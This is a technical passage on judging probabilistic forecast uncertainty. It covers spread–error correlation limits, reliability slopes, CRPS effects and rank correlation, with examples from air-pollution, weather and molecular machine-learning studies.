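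The fluid maps are the better evidence because the true value is available at every point. No observations exist in the gaps between Delhi's buses to compare with the forecast, so a wide spread there is plausible but untested. Any square that the buses never enter is also never a training target, which is the situation Zhou and colleagues' theorem describes.

Chauhan and colleagues found that the errors of a random forest, a standard method, grew with the pollution level. A model whose spread simply increased with its predicted concentration could therefore have a wider spread where its errors were larger. So even where a bus was present, a match between spread and error in Delhi might have little to do with the sensors.

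### What the analysis leaves out

Valencia and colleagues write the correlation of 0.7 as ρ but do not name the coefficient. The symbol could mean Pearson's coefficient, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, or Spearman's, which compares only their ranks. A few cases with very large errors can change Pearson's coefficient a lot while barely affecting Spearman's.

The meaning of "per-sample" matters more. It could refer to a test case, with the spread averaged over the map and the CRPS averaged over the targets. The correlation would then show that SOLID's spread is wider for hard maps than for easy ones, but not that it is wider in the hard parts of a map. "Per-sample" could also refer to a single grid point, and the claim in the paper's introduction that SOLID learns "to identify the regions that are hardest to predict" depends on this reading. It cannot refer to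 one of the 100 draws, because a single draw has no spread.

A correlation of 0.7 would be much more impressive at single grid points than for per-sample averages. The error at one point is a single random draw, and averaging over about 200 targets removes much of that randomness. Valencia and colleagues also tie the 0.7 to "uncertainty maps", which suggests grid points, but the caption of the figure they cite includes "per-sample".

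The SOLID paper also doesn't give the number of cases in the figure, the dataset, or the sensor density. If the cases had different densities, the density alone could produce a high correlation. SOLID's average CRPS is about twelve times as high at 4% density as at 40%, so a forecaster that based its spread only on the number of sensors, with a wider spread for fewer sensors, would then do well on this check. The figure also measures error by the CRPS, which depends on the spread as well as on the error of the ensemble mean, so the two quantities it compares are not independent. For example, when the mean is close to the truth, a wider spread by itself makes the score worse.

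Sensor density also affects the distance check. If the figure uses the default scattered layout, nearly all of its points lie within five grid spacings of a sensor, so it would show little about large gaps, where an operator would most want a reliable warning.

The correlation directly tests the claim that the spread is larger where the errors are larger, but the missing details make its strength hard to judge. The distance result supports this claim only if the errors also grow away from the sensors, as the scores of 0.025 and 0.066 suggest they do in the fluid. Neither result bears on the other two claims, that the spread has the right average size and that SOLID can detect its own mistakes.

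Valencia and colleagues could easily have tested whether the predicted uncertainty was the right size for the fluid. With 100 samples and the true value at each grid point, they could have counted how often the truth fell between roughly the fifth and ninety-fifth ranked samples. They could also have computed a rank histogram and a spread–error ratio from the same data. They report none of the three. In their uncertainty analysis, "coverage" refers to where the sensors are, not how often an interval contains the truth. Their impact statement does recommend calibration checks before real-world use.

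Another study of Delhi's air has the opposite gap, because it measured how often its intervals contained the truth, but their width doesn't show which stations are harder to forecast. Vashishtha (2026), in *OmniST*, forecast PM2.5 from 37 fixed monitoring stations and left five of them out of training. Each 90% interval extended above and below the forecast by a margin that 90% of past errors at the training stations did not exceed, and at any one time this margin was the same for every station. At the five unseen stations, the intervals contained the truth 91.5% of the time. With a margin fixed in advance, coverage fell to 50% late in the test year. Updating the margin from recent errors brought overall coverage back to 89%.

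## How closely would a perfect forecaster's spread follow its error?

Even a perfect forecaster, one that predicted the exact distribution of every outcome, would not reach a correlation of 1 between its spread and its error, so 1 is the wrong benchmark for the 0.7 that Valencia and colleagues report for SOLID. At single places and times, the perfect forecaster's correlation would be only about 0.4 to 0.5 in typical weather. With spread and error each averaged over a map, it could reach 0.97.

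The spread gives only the typical size of the errors, so the correlation between spread and error may be low even for a perfect forecaster, as the Glossary of Meteorology's *Spread skill correlation* notes.

### Houtekamer's model

In 1993 the meteorologist Houtekamer worked out how high the correlation can go. Grimit and Mass turned the model into a simulation, which repeats these steps many times:

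1. Draw the true uncertainty σ for the case. Its logarithm follows a normal distribution with standard deviation β, the spread variability.
2. Draw the ensemble members from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
3. Draw the outcome from the same distribution.
4. Record the spread and the absolute error of the ensemble mean.

The forecaster is perfect because the outcome is statistically indistinguishable from an ensemble member. If β is 0, every case is equally uncertain. At β = 0.3, σ varies by a factor of 2.7 across the middle 90% of cases, and at β = 0.5 it varies by a factor of 5.2.

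With unlimited members, the spread equals σ and the absolute error is σ|z|, where z is a standard normal draw. The error is therefore the product of something the forecaster knows and pure luck. More generally, let the error measure be σc, where c is the luck and is independent of σ. Then

covariance of σ and σc = E(c) · Var(σ)

variance of σc = E(c²) · E(σ²) − E(c)² · E(σ)²

Let q = E(σ)²/E(σ²) and k = E(c)²/E(c²). The squared correlation is then

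r² = k(1 − q) / (1 − kq)

For a log-normal σ, q = exp(−β²). The average of |z| is √(2/π) and the average of z² is 1, so k = 2/π, or 0.637. At β = 0.3, q is 0.914, r² is 0.131 and the correlation is 0.36.

The CRPS of a normal forecast is also σ times a function of z. That function has a mean of 0.564 and a mean square of 0.481, so k is 0.662. Some researchers correlate the ensemble variance with the squared error instead. In that case σ² replaces σ, q becomes exp(−4β²), and k is 1/3. The formula gives these correlations for a perfect forecaster:

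| β | Range of σ, middle 90% of cases | Spread and absolute error | Spread and CRPS | Variance and squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | factor of 1.4 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | factor of 2.7 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | factor of 5.2 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| 1 | factor of 27 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Upper limit | unlimited | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.58 |

The correlation between spread and error has an upper limit of √k, which is √(2/π) for the absolute error. It stays below 1 however much the uncertainty varies, because a very uncertain forecast can still be close to the truth by chance.

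Grimit and Mass put β at 0.3 to 0.5 for real weather ensembles, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.36 to 0.53 between spread and absolute error. The formula for r² also holds for other distributions of σ, provided q is calculated from the distribution in question. In the town where σ is 1 degree on settled days and 3 degrees on unsettled ones, q is 2²/5, or 0.8, and the ideal forecaster's correlation is 0.51.

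For a perfect forecaster to reach 0.7 at single locations, β would have to be about 0.82 with the CRPS, or 0.89 with the absolute error. At a β of 0.82, the uncertainty would vary by a factor of 15 across the middle 90% of cases. A β of 0.82 is well above the usual range for weather, but a dataset could reach or exceed it by mixing places close to a sensor with places far from one, or maps with few sensors and maps with many.

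The range of 0.3 to 0.5 may be too high, because the spread of a small ensemble fluctuates by chance. Grimit and Mass ran ensembles of eight members. With normally distributed members, an ensemble of that size would have a β of about 0.29 even if the true uncertainty never changed. These fluctuations also weaken the correlation between the spread and the absolute error. At a true β of 0.3, the correlation is 0.36 with unlimited members, 0.34 with fifty and 0.28 with ten.

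The same calculation applies outside weather. Pernot (2022), in *Prediction uncertainty validation for computational chemists*, generated 1,000 synthetic errors from normal distributions whose standard deviations were the stated uncertainties, which ranged from 0.01 to 0.05. The rank correlation between uncertainty and absolute error was only 0.49, and the formula above gives 0.52 for the linear correlation. According to Pernot, a rank correlation of 1 would require an "oracle", for example one whose stated uncertainty was proportional to the actual error. Pernot also points out that a small uncertainty should mean a small error, but a small error can come from a forecast with any uncertainty.

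Low correlations have led some researchers to look for better predictors of error than the variance, such as the share of members in the most popular category. Grimit and Mass compared several in simulations with β = 0.5 and fifty members. Past errors from cases with a similar variance were better for forecasting the size of the error, while the share in the most popular category was better for predicting whether the outcome would fall in the expected one of ten categories. The full ensemble distribution beat both, but it improved the CRPS of the predicted errors by only 6% over a forecast that used all past errors regardless of the spread.

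### Averaging over a map

Now suppose 100 pixels of a map share the same σ and have independent errors. Their average absolute error is still σ times luck, but the luck is now an average of 100 draws and varies much less. This raises k from 0.637 to 0.994. At β = 0.3, the correlation rises from 0.36 to 0.97, and averaging the CRPS instead of the absolute error also gives 0.97. At the same β, six or seven pixels are enough for a correlation of 0.7.

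On real maps, errors at neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so 100 pixels may contain only a few independent errors. Uncertainty also differs between pixels. If σ varied independently from pixel to pixel as well as from map to map, averaging would not raise the correlation between spread and error, because it would shrink the differences in spread as fast as the random variation in error. Averaging helps only to the extent that the pixels of a map tend to have high or low σ together.

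A correlation of 0.7 is therefore higher than a perfect forecaster would reach at single pixels with β = 0.3, but well below what it would reach for averages over 100 such pixels. To interpret the correlation, a reader needs to know whether each point in the comparison is a pixel, a map or something else.

Averaging can also produce a high correlation when the changes in spread hardly affect the CRPS. At β = 0.1, about two-thirds of cases have an uncertainty within 10% of the typical value, yet the correlation for averages over 100 pixels is 0.80. A forecaster that issued the long-run error distribution every time would have a CRPS only about 0.25% worse.

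Jewson warns in *Probabilistic forecasts of temperature* that the correlation between spread and error may be high even when the variations in uncertainty are too small, relative to its average level, to improve the forecast. In Houtekamer's model, this can't happen at single locations, where the correlation at β = 0.1 is only 0.13, but it can happen once researchers average errors over a map. To measure directly how much the uncertainty varies, Jewson suggests dividing the standard deviation of the calibrated spread by its mean. This ratio is close to β when β is small.

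### Separating the forecaster from the weather

Every row in the table of correlations describes the same perfect forecaster, and only the weather differs between rows. This makes the correlation a poor way to compare forecasters in different places or on different problems.

Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, tested this on forecasts from the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction. They expected the correlation between spread and error to be higher where the spread varied more from day to day, and the geographical pattern of the correlation was related to that of the spread's variability. They also argued that the spread is most useful as a predictor when it is extremely large or small for the location. In simulations by Grimit and Mass, knowing the spread also helped most when the ensemble was widest or narrowest,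 and least when it was in between.

Two winters of forecasts were too few to explain why the spread varied, so a follow-up study, described in NOAA's *The relationship between spread and skill in the operational NCEP ensemble forecasts*, ran a simplified atmospheric model over 21 winters. For three-day forecasts, β was highest over the eastern Pacific and eastern Atlantic, where slow shifts in the jet streams change how fast small errors grow. The study's map shades high values of β, starting at 0.28. At that value, the correlation between a perfect forecaster's spread and its error would be about 0.34.

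Hopson (2014), in *Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship*, considers this the most serious flaw in the correlation. The correlation mixes the reliability of the forecaster with the stability of the physical system, so a low value could be due to either. Hopson proposes asking instead whether the spread varies enough to justify running an ensemble, and whether the expected error changes with the spread. The theoretical limit on the correlation helps answer the first question, and the actual correlation relative to that limit helps answer the second.

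In an earlier presentation, *Verifying the Relationship between Ensemble Forecast Spread and Skill*, Hopson, Weiss and Webster show how to estimate the limit without assuming a log-normal σ. They pick one ensemble member at random, treat it as the truth and calculate the correlation again. The ensemble is then perfect by construction, since the "truth" comes from the same distribution as the other members.

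Hopson and colleagues applied this to ECMWF rainfall forecasts for the Brahmaputra basin at four lead times between one and ten days. When error was measured against observed rainfall, its correlation with spread was between 0.33 and 0.41. The perfect-model correlations were only 0.49 to 0.68, so the real forecasts achieved between 49% and 74% of what was possible. They also tried a simple statistical model in which the expected error depended only on the amount of rain in the forecast. Its expected error correlated better with the actual error than the ensemble's spread did, so much of the ensemble's apparent skill at predicting its own error may have been obtainable from the forecast rainfall amount alone.

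The perfect-model limit depends on the ensemble's own variations in spread, which may be wrong. The limit is too high if the ensemble exaggerates these variations and too low if it understates them. Hopson found a related trade-off when testing forecasts of temperature in the western United States and of the Brahmaputra's flow. Statistical correction could make the relationship between spread and error as reliable as a perfect ensemble's, but doing so lost some of the information that the varying spread could have provided.

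### Grouping cases by spread

Pooling cases with a similar spread, as Grimit and Mass suggest, removes most of the random variation in the squared error. For a normal forecast, the squared error in a single case has a mean of σ² and a standard deviation of 1.41σ², so σ can hardly be estimated from one case. The average over 200 independent cases with the same σ has a standard deviation of 10% of σ².

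Plotting each group's average squared error against its average variance shows how spread relates to error much more clearly than plotting single cases. For a perfect forecaster with a large ensemble, the groups lie on the diagonal. Grimit's thesis, *Probabilistic mesoscale forecast error prediction using short-range ensembles*, defines a perfect relationship between spread and error this way.

One could then calculate the correlation across groups, which should be close to 1 for a perfect forecaster. Hopson and colleagues did this and got a value near 1 for their perfect model, but an ensemble with no skill produced a broad range of values. The plausible range for ECMWF's rainfall forecasts overlapped with both. A correlation also doesn't show whether errors grow by the right amount as the spread grows.

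The spread-reliability slope measures how much the expected squared error changes with the ensemble variance. To calculate it, Rupp, Spaeth and Birner (2026), in *A spread-versus-error framework*, sort the cases at a location by ensemble variance and divide them into ten groups of equal size. They then plot each group's average squared error against its average variance and take the slope of a straight line fitted through the ten points. A slope of 1 means that the expected squared error rises by the same amount as the variance. A slope of 0 means that changes in the spread carry no information about the error.

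The squared errors are multiplied by M/(M + 1), where M is the number of ensemble members, to correct for the ensemble's finite size. The mean of a finite ensemble differs by chance from the mean of the distribution its members are drawn from, which adds σ²/M to the expected squared error, where σ² is that distribution's variance.

An ensemble whose variance is always too small by the same amount can still have a slope of 1, so the overall size of the spread needs a separate check, the spread–error ratio.

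An alternative to grouping is to take the logarithms of both spread and error, as Van Schaeybroeck (2015) does in *A probabilistic approach to forecast the uncertainty with ensemble spread*. Luck, z, is then added to the logarithm of the uncertainty, since ln|σz| = ln σ + ln|z|. The scatter is therefore the same at every level of spread, and an ordinary regression should give a perfect forecaster with a large ensemble a slope of 1. The correlation between the logarithms is still low, at 0.26 for β = 0.3 and 0.41 for β = 0.5, because a few errors very close to zero have very large negative logarithms.

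### How ensemble size flattens the slope

Grouping averages out the random variation in the errors but not in the spread. A ten-member ensemble is sometimes unusually wide by chance. The group with the widest spreads contains many such cases, so its errors are smaller on average than expected from the spread. The opposite happens in the group with the narrowest spreads. The line through the groups is therefore too flat, even if the forecaster is perfect.

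Rupp and colleagues demonstrate this with a toy model. The true standard deviation takes five values, from 0.7 to 1.3, and both the ensemble members and the outcome come from normal distributions with those standard deviations. With 100 members and 3,000 cases, the slope was 0.99. Reducing the ensemble to ten members flattened the slope, as did narrowing the range of the true standard deviation to 0.925–1.075.

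Spaeth and Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates*, give the formula for a perfect forecaster:

expected slope = Var(σ²) / [Var(σ²) + average sampling variance of s²]

Here s² is the ensemble variance, and its sampling variance is 2σ⁴/(M − 1) if the members are normally distributed. For the toy model, this gives an expected slope of 0.39 with ten members. With 100 members, it is 0.88 for the original range of uncertainty, 0.35 for the narrow range and 0.94 for a range of 0.475 to 1.525. The slope of 0.99 in the main experiment was therefore probably a little high by chance. With 3,000 cases, the slope has a standard error of about 0.07.

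For the log-normal uncertainties in Houtekamer's model, a perfect forecaster's expected slopes are:

| β | 10 members | 50 members | 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

The slope, like the correlation, therefore depends on how much the uncertainty varies. Adding ensemble members reduces this dependence for the slope, but it cannot raise the correlation at single locations above Houtekamer's limit.

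Rupp and colleagues also simulated forecasters whose predicted uncertainty was wrong. Exaggerating the changes in uncertainty makes the slope too low, and understating them can raise it above 1. A slope close to 1 can therefore come from two faults that cancel out, such as a small ensemble and a model whose spread varies too little. With only 60 cases, the slope's standard error is nearly 0.5, and one simulation of a perfect forecaster gave a slope above 1 while another gave a negative slope.

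### Slopes of real forecasts

Rupp and colleagues applied the method to ECMWF's winter forecasts for 14 to 46 days ahead. They examined the height at which the air pressure is 1,000 hPa, which reflects the pressure near the ground. At a point in northern Europe, the slope was 0.62 across 568 forecasts with fifty members each. In parts of eastern Canada, the slope was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and it did not improve noticeably with 100 members.

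Even a perfect forecaster might have a slope near zero at the Canadian point, so the model's low slope there does not necessarily mean that it predicts its errors worse than in Europe. The spread at that point differed little from one forecast to another, and those differences shrank with ensemble size about as fast as pure sampling noise would. Forecasts for that region therefore seem to be about equally uncertain all winter. In northern Europe, part of the variation between forecasts remained in large ensembles. Rupp and colleagues attribute this to slow influences on the weather, such as the state of the polar stratosphere, which can make some weeks easier to forecast than others.

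To check how far faults in the model lowered the slopes, they treated one ensemble member as the truth, as Hopson and colleagues had done. The average slope over the northern hemisphere was 0.395 in this perfect-model test and 0.391 against the real atmosphere. Even a perfect ensemble of fifty members would therefore have an average slope this low. The two slopes differed more within individual regions, where errors in the model's response to the slow influences may matter.

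Even the European slope is compatible with a low correlation between spread and error. If that ensemble were perfect, with normally distributed members, a slope of 0.62 would imply a β of about 0.13. An ensemble with unlimited members and that β would have a correlation of only 0.17 between its spread and its absolute error on single days.

About a third of the slope in the European result also came from differences between parts of the season, which a forecaster could have learned from the date alone. When Rupp and colleagues removed the average seasonal changes from both spread and error, the slope fell from 0.63 to 0.41 (they give the original value as both 0.62 and 0.63).

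Averaging the spread and the error over days 14 to 46 of each forecast raised the slope, because most of the day-to-day changes in spread within a forecast were noise. With this averaging, a ten-member ensemble could do better than larger ensembles did on daily values. The days of one forecast share much of their uncertainty, so averaging over them helps for the same reason as averaging over a map.

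A known slope can also help correct the spread. If the slope is 0.62 and today's variance is 50% above its long-run average, the expected squared error is 31% above average. Rupp and colleagues propose a correction of this kind and describe it as pulling unreliable variations towards the average. However, their printed formula divides the deviation by the slope, which would enlarge it, whereas multiplying by the slope gives the effect they describe.

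Spaeth and Roberts estimate the slope a perfect forecaster would have with the same number of ensemble members, so a slope below 1 doesn't automatically count as a failure. To do this, they estimate the sampling noise from the ensemble members alone, without observations. They tested the method on ECMWF forecasts of weekly average temperature in the fourth week ahead, using ten-member ensembles for the winters and springs of 2005 to 2024. The map of estimated slopes matched the map from a perfect-model test almost exactly, with a correlation above 0.99.

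The slopes against real temperatures differed significantly from the estimates over about 15% of the area. At the 95% confidence level, chance alone would produce about 5%, so there may be some real faults, but most of the flattening comes from the small ensembles. Small ensembles also make faults harder to find, because they flatten the slopes of both good and bad forecasters, which makes those slopes more alike.

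## How can a badly calibrated forecaster still show a high correlation?

A badly calibrated forecaster can show a high correlation between its spread and its error because correlation ignores the scale of the spread. Spreads that are all ten times too small give the same correlation as the correct ones. If the test measures error by the CRPS, the spread also affects the score directly. Mixing easy and hard cases produces a correlation too, whenever something else, such as lead time, increases both the spread and the errors. A low correlation is not proof of bad calibration either, since even a perfect forecaster can have one.

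### Spreads of the wrong size

The linear correlation between the spread s and the absolute error |e| is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. If a forecaster divides every spread by ten, the covariance and the standard deviation of s both become ten times smaller, so the correlation stays the same, but the intervals are now far too narrow. A 95% interval from a normal forecast extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the centre. When the stated standard deviation is a tenth of the true one, the interval extends only 0.196 true standard deviations each way and contains 2Φ(0.196) − 1, or about 16%, of outcomes.

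Adding the same amount to every spread doesn't change the correlation either. In the town with settled and unsettled days, the ideal forecaster issues spreads of 1 and 3 degrees, which have a correlation of 0.51 with the absolute error. A forecaster that issued 2.00 on settled days and 2.01 on unsettled ones would also get 0.51, even though its spreads are almost the same on both kinds of day.

Spearman's rank correlation uses only the order of the values, so squaring every spread or taking its logarithm leaves the correlation unchanged. Pernot points out that uncertainties could rank the errors perfectly and still fail a calibration test.

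### How the spread gets into the CRPS

Suppose the centre of a normal forecast always equals the observed value, while its spread σ varies at random. The CRPS is then 0.234σ, so its correlation with the spread is exactly 1, even though there are no errors for the spread to predict.

The second term of the continuous ranked probability score rewards spread, because the formula subtracts it, although *Trajectory learning for ensemble forecasts via the continuous ranked probability score* (2025) describes it as a penalty on spread. The penalty comes from the first term, which grows faster when the forecast is already too wide.

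Now let the errors have a standard deviation of 1, still unrelated to the spread. A normal forecast with the right centre then has

expected CRPS = √(2/π)·√(1 + σ²) − σ/√π

The expected CRPS is 0.61 at σ = 0.5, 0.56 at σ = 1, 0.66 at σ = 2 and 0.83 at σ = 3. It is lowest at σ = 1, the correct spread. If a forecaster's spreads are all above 1, the wider forecasts score worse and the correlation is positive. If they are all below 1, the wider forecasts score better and the correlation is negative.

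The effect can be large. Suppose an over-dispersed forecaster tosses a coin each day to choose a spread of 2 or 3. Half the gap between the two expected scores is 0.087. For a fixed spread, the variance of the CRPS is

(2/π)(1 + σ²)·[√(1 − r²) + r·arcsin r − 1], where r = 1/(1 + σ²)

which averages 0.048 over the two spreads. The correlation between spread and CRPS is then 0.087/√(0.087² + 0.048), or 0.37. A perfect forecaster whose true uncertainty alternated between 2 and 3 would reach only 0.26. On this check, the coin-tosser beats it.

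Averaging over a map makes this worse. If each coin toss sets the spread for 100 pixels with independent errors, the correlation between the spread and the average CRPS rises to 0.97. An under-dispersed forecaster choosing between spreads of 0.25 and 0.5 would have a correlation of −0.06 at single pixels and −0.54 for map averages.

The same formulas show what happens in the town if a forecaster reads the weather map correctly but multiplies every spread by a constant:

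| Spread relative to the correct one | Outcomes inside the 95% interval | Correlation of spread with absolute error | Correlation of spread with CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 16% | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Half | 67% | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Correct | 95% | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Double | over 99.9% | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Ten times | practically 100% | 0.51 | 0.999 |

Making the spread ten times too wide raises its correlation with the CRPS to almost 1. So a strong correlation between SOLID's uncertainty and its CRPS could partly reflect a spread that is too wide.

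Correlating the spread with the absolute or squared error of the ensemble mean avoids the problem, because neither depends on the spread. For the coin-tosser, both correlations are zero.

Comparing average scores is not a good substitute, because the CRPS responds only weakly to day-to-day variations in spread, as Leutbecher and Haiden (2020) note in a set of slides. In the town, the forecaster who ignores the map and issues the long-run distribution every day has an average CRPS only 6% worse than the ideal forecaster's.

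### Mixing easy and hard cases

When a test pools several groups of cases, the covariance between spread and error has two parts:

pooled covariance = average covariance within the groups + covariance between the group averages

The second part can be large even if the first is zero. Suppose temperature errors have a standard deviation of 1 degree one day ahead and 4 degrees ten days ahead, and the forecaster's average spread matches these values. Within each lead time, the spread also fluctuates randomly by about 10%, independently of the error, so the correlation there is zero.

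Pooling equal numbers of the two kinds of forecast gives a covariance of 1.80 between spread and absolute error, all of it due to the difference between lead times. The standard deviations are 1.53 for the spread and 2.13 for the absolute error, so the pooled correlation is 1.80/(1.53 × 2.13), or 0.55. Averaging the errors over 100 independent pixels would raise it to 0.97. Yet the user learns from the spread only that ten-day forecasts are less accurate than one-day forecasts, which they already knew.

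The number of sensors can have the same effect. Suppose a forecaster's true uncertainty at sensor densities of 4%, 10% and 40% is proportional to SOLID's average CRPS at each density. Suppose also that its spread is correct on average at each density but is the same for every prediction at that density. If the three densities were mixed in equal parts, the correlation between spread and CRPS would be 0.65 at single locations and above 0.99 for averages over 200 independent targets. Distance from the sensors can raise the correlation in the same way, by affecting both spread and CRPS.

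The amplitude of the field can also produce a high correlation between spread and error. If a rainfall model's samples typically differ from their mean by 30% of the forecast amount, the spread is automatically wider in storms than in drizzle. Errors are usually larger in storms too. Testing whether the spread adds information beyond the forecast amount requires comparing cases with similar amounts.

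Pooling stations can also hide a real relationship between spread and error. Suppose the true uncertainty at a coastal station is 1 or 2 degrees, but the forecaster's spread is three times too wide, at 3 or 6. At a mountain station, the true uncertainty is 3 or 6 degrees and the spread is three times too narrow, at 1 or 2. Within each station, the correlation between spread and absolute error is 0.39. Pooling the two stations gives a correlation of −0.25, because the coastal station has wider spreads but smaller errors.

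Weather researchers often guard against these effects by limiting which data they pool. *Ensemble methods for neural network-based weather forecasts* (2020) calculates a separate correlation for each lead time. Rupp and colleagues left out the first two weeks of each forecast because spread and error both grow quickly then, which would have created a trivial relationship between them. They also repeated the analysis with only days 28 to 46 and found similar large-scale patterns. Spaeth and Roberts took steps to limit the seasonal cycle's contribution to the relationship.

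A pooled correlation is a valid way to check whether the spread distinguishes one-day forecasts from ten-day ones. But a user who knows the lead time, the season and the number of sensors could estimate the error from past cases with the same values. It is more useful to test whether the spread improves on that estimate.

### Jewson's argument about useful information

In 2004 Jewson argued that the correlation between spread and error does not measure how much useful information the spread contains. Researchers calculate this correlation in four ways, pairing the error e, as |e| or e², with the spread s, as s or s². Raw ensembles usually need correcting before use, and one of Jewson's corrections replaces s with γ + δs, where γ adjusts the overall level of uncertainty and δ adjusts the size of its variations. Another does the same for variances.

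Shifting or stretching a variable doesn't change its linear correlations, so correlations that use s are the same before and after the first correction, and those that use s² are the same before and after the second. This means the final correlation can be found without correcting the forecasts, but also that it contains no information about γ and δ, which determine whether the variations in spread matter.

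The town's forecaster with spreads of 2.00 and 2.01 seems to issue a constant spread, but multiplying its spreads by δ = 200 and adding γ = −399 gives the correct values, 1 and 3. Jewson therefore holds that we can judge the spread's usefulness only after correcting it.

Jewson suggests comparing the corrected spread's variations with the variations in the forecast temperature, as well as with the spread's mean. If the expected temperature changes a lot from day to day while the uncertainty hardly changes, predicting the uncertainty adds little. A year of ECMWF forecasts for London Heathrow was much closer to this case than to the opposite. Jewson's other test is whether including the spread makes the observed temperatures more probable under the forecast. Including it made little difference for ECMWF temperature forecasts.

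*The Assessment and Calibration of Ensemble Seasonal Forecasts* (Jewson, Doblas-Reyes and Hagedorn, 2003) had already applied the first correction to forecasts of monthly sea temperature in the equatorial Pacific. It used 176 past nine-member ensemble forecasts from each of two models. The ensemble means were informative for all six months, but the spread was informative for only two months in ECMWF's model and four in Météo-France's.

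Even then, the corrected spread varied little. For ECMWF's model, its standard deviation was 14% of its mean in the first month and 5% in the second. If errors are normally distributed and the spread is the right size, 14% implies a correlation of only 0.18 between spread and absolute error.

Small variations after correction could mean that the actual uncertainty barely changes, or that the ensemble predicts changes in it poorly. *Moment based methods for ensemble assessment and calibration* suggests that poor prediction is the likely explanation for the forecasts it examines, and describes this as the optimistic view because better ensembles could then make the spread more useful.

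### Rank correlation in chemistry and regression

Chemists who predict molecular properties with machine learning often judge the uncertainties by rank correlation. *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025) calls it a standard metric for the quality of an uncertainty ranking and recommends high values when evaluating calibration schemes. But a scheme that only scales or shifts all the uncertainties by the same amount doesn't change their order, so the rank correlation stays the same even if the calibration improves.

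Rank correlations are also hard to interpret. *Uncertain of uncertainties?* (Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues, 2023) cites one group that took values of 0.2 to 0.65 as a sign that the uncertainty was a useful proxy for error, and another that took 0.52 as a reason not to rely on the ranking. The paper therefore proposes comparing the observed correlation with a reference value. To get it, one draws random errors from the stated uncertainties, calculates the rank correlation between the two, and averages the result over many repeats, typically 1,000. This average is the correlation to expect if the uncertainties are correct and the errors are normally distributed.

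Their tests include a neural network that predicts how readily a molecule dissolves in fat rather than water. They estimated the uncertainty of each prediction from the molecule's distance to the ten most similar training molecules, measuring similarity in either of two layers of the network. Both sets of uncertainties belonged to the same predictions, so the errors were identical:

| Layer | Rank correlation | Reference value | Slope of error against stated uncertainty (ideal: 1) |
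|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 0.17 | 0.24 | 1.20 |
| Earlier layer | 0.23 | 0.13 | 1.85 |

The earlier layer had the higher rank correlation, but it was worse calibrated because its uncertainties varied much less than the errors. After Rasmussen and colleagues refitted its uncertainties with a more flexible offset, the rank correlation remained at 0.23 and the reference value rose to 0.24, making the two nearly equal.

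A forecaster can match the reference value and still be badly calibrated. Dividing all the uncertainties by ten would also divide the simulated errors by ten, leaving both rank correlations unchanged. Comparing with the reference value reveals uncertainties that vary too much or too little relative to their average, but not ones that are all too small by the same factor. Rasmussen and colleagues prefer to group the cases by uncertainty and compare the typical error in each group with the stated uncertainty, which reveals both faults.

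*Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression* (Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) advises against using rank correlation at all, partly because it was near zero in the paper's experiments. In one experiment, the noise varied strongly with the input, yet even the true distribution's uncertainty had a rank correlation of just 0.03 with the errors. The correlation should be about 0.5 for the noise described, so a mistake in the calculation seems likely, and this result is weak evidence against rank correlation.

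The area under the sparsification error (AUSE) has been recommended as an alternative to correlation. It is calculated by removing the most uncertain cases step by step and tracking the average error of the rest. AUSE measures how far this curve lies above the one obtained by removing the largest errors first, so zero is best. But AUSE also uses only the order of the uncertainties, and *Confidence curves for UQ validation* (2022) argues that no measure with this limitation can test calibration.

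Another experiment by Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues shows that a forecaster can rank its errors well and still be badly calibrated. The outcome lay on one of two curves with equal probability, and the gap between them varied with the input. An ensemble of networks centred its forecast midway between the curves, where outcomes rarely fell, and gave it a wide spread. The outcome was always about half the gap away from that midpoint, so the spread predicted the size of the error almost perfectly. The ensemble's AUSE was 0.007, against 0.58 for a model that had learned both curves, but its calibration error was more than ten times that model's.

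Conversely, *Evaluating uncertainty-based active learning for accelerating the generalization of molecular property prediction* reports a method that gave well-calibrated uncertainties but did poorly on the metrics for unfamiliar molecules. No method did consistently well on all four metrics.

### Is the order enough?

A high correlation can be enough for the many purposes where only the order of the uncertainties matters. *Single-model uncertainty quantification in neural network potentials* (2023) uses rank correlation because its purpose is active learning, or choosing new training examples where the model is most wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification Using Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction* (2020) describes rank correlation as appropriate for relative measures of uncertainty, such as distance from the training data. A city with ten spare air-quality monitors only needs to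 know which ten places have the most uncertain forecasts. But to issue a warning whenever the chance of dangerous pollution exceeds 20%, the city needs the predicted spread to be the right size.

*Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (Tolloso, Bacciu and Bonati, 2026) provides good evidence that correlation can rise while calibration worsens. The study trained ensembles of ten networks to predict the energy of molecules, using only lower-energy arrangements of each molecule's atoms, then tested them on both lower- and higher-energy arrangements. One ensemble was first trained on less accurate calculations that take less computing. Its rank correlation between uncertainty and squared error rose from 0.46 on lower-energy arrangements to 0.64 on higher-energy ones. Its calibration error, the average relative gap between predicted variance and squared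 error, rose from 0.43 to 2.97, which means that squared errors on the higher-energy arrangements were about four times as large as the ensemble predicted.

The ranking was still useful for choosing training data. Tolloso and colleagues trained the ensemble on 500 arrangements chosen from 2,500 higher-energy ones. Its error on other high-energy arrangements started at about 59 meV per atom, and choosing the most uncertain arrangements reduced it by 2.3 to 2.5 meV per atom more than choosing at random did.

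A wrong scale is easy to correct. If a forecaster's spreads are all a tenth of the correct size, the spread–error ratio on past cases will be 0.1. Dividing the spreads by 0.1 corrects the intervals without changing their order. More flexible methods fit an increasing curve that converts each predicted variance into an expected squared error.

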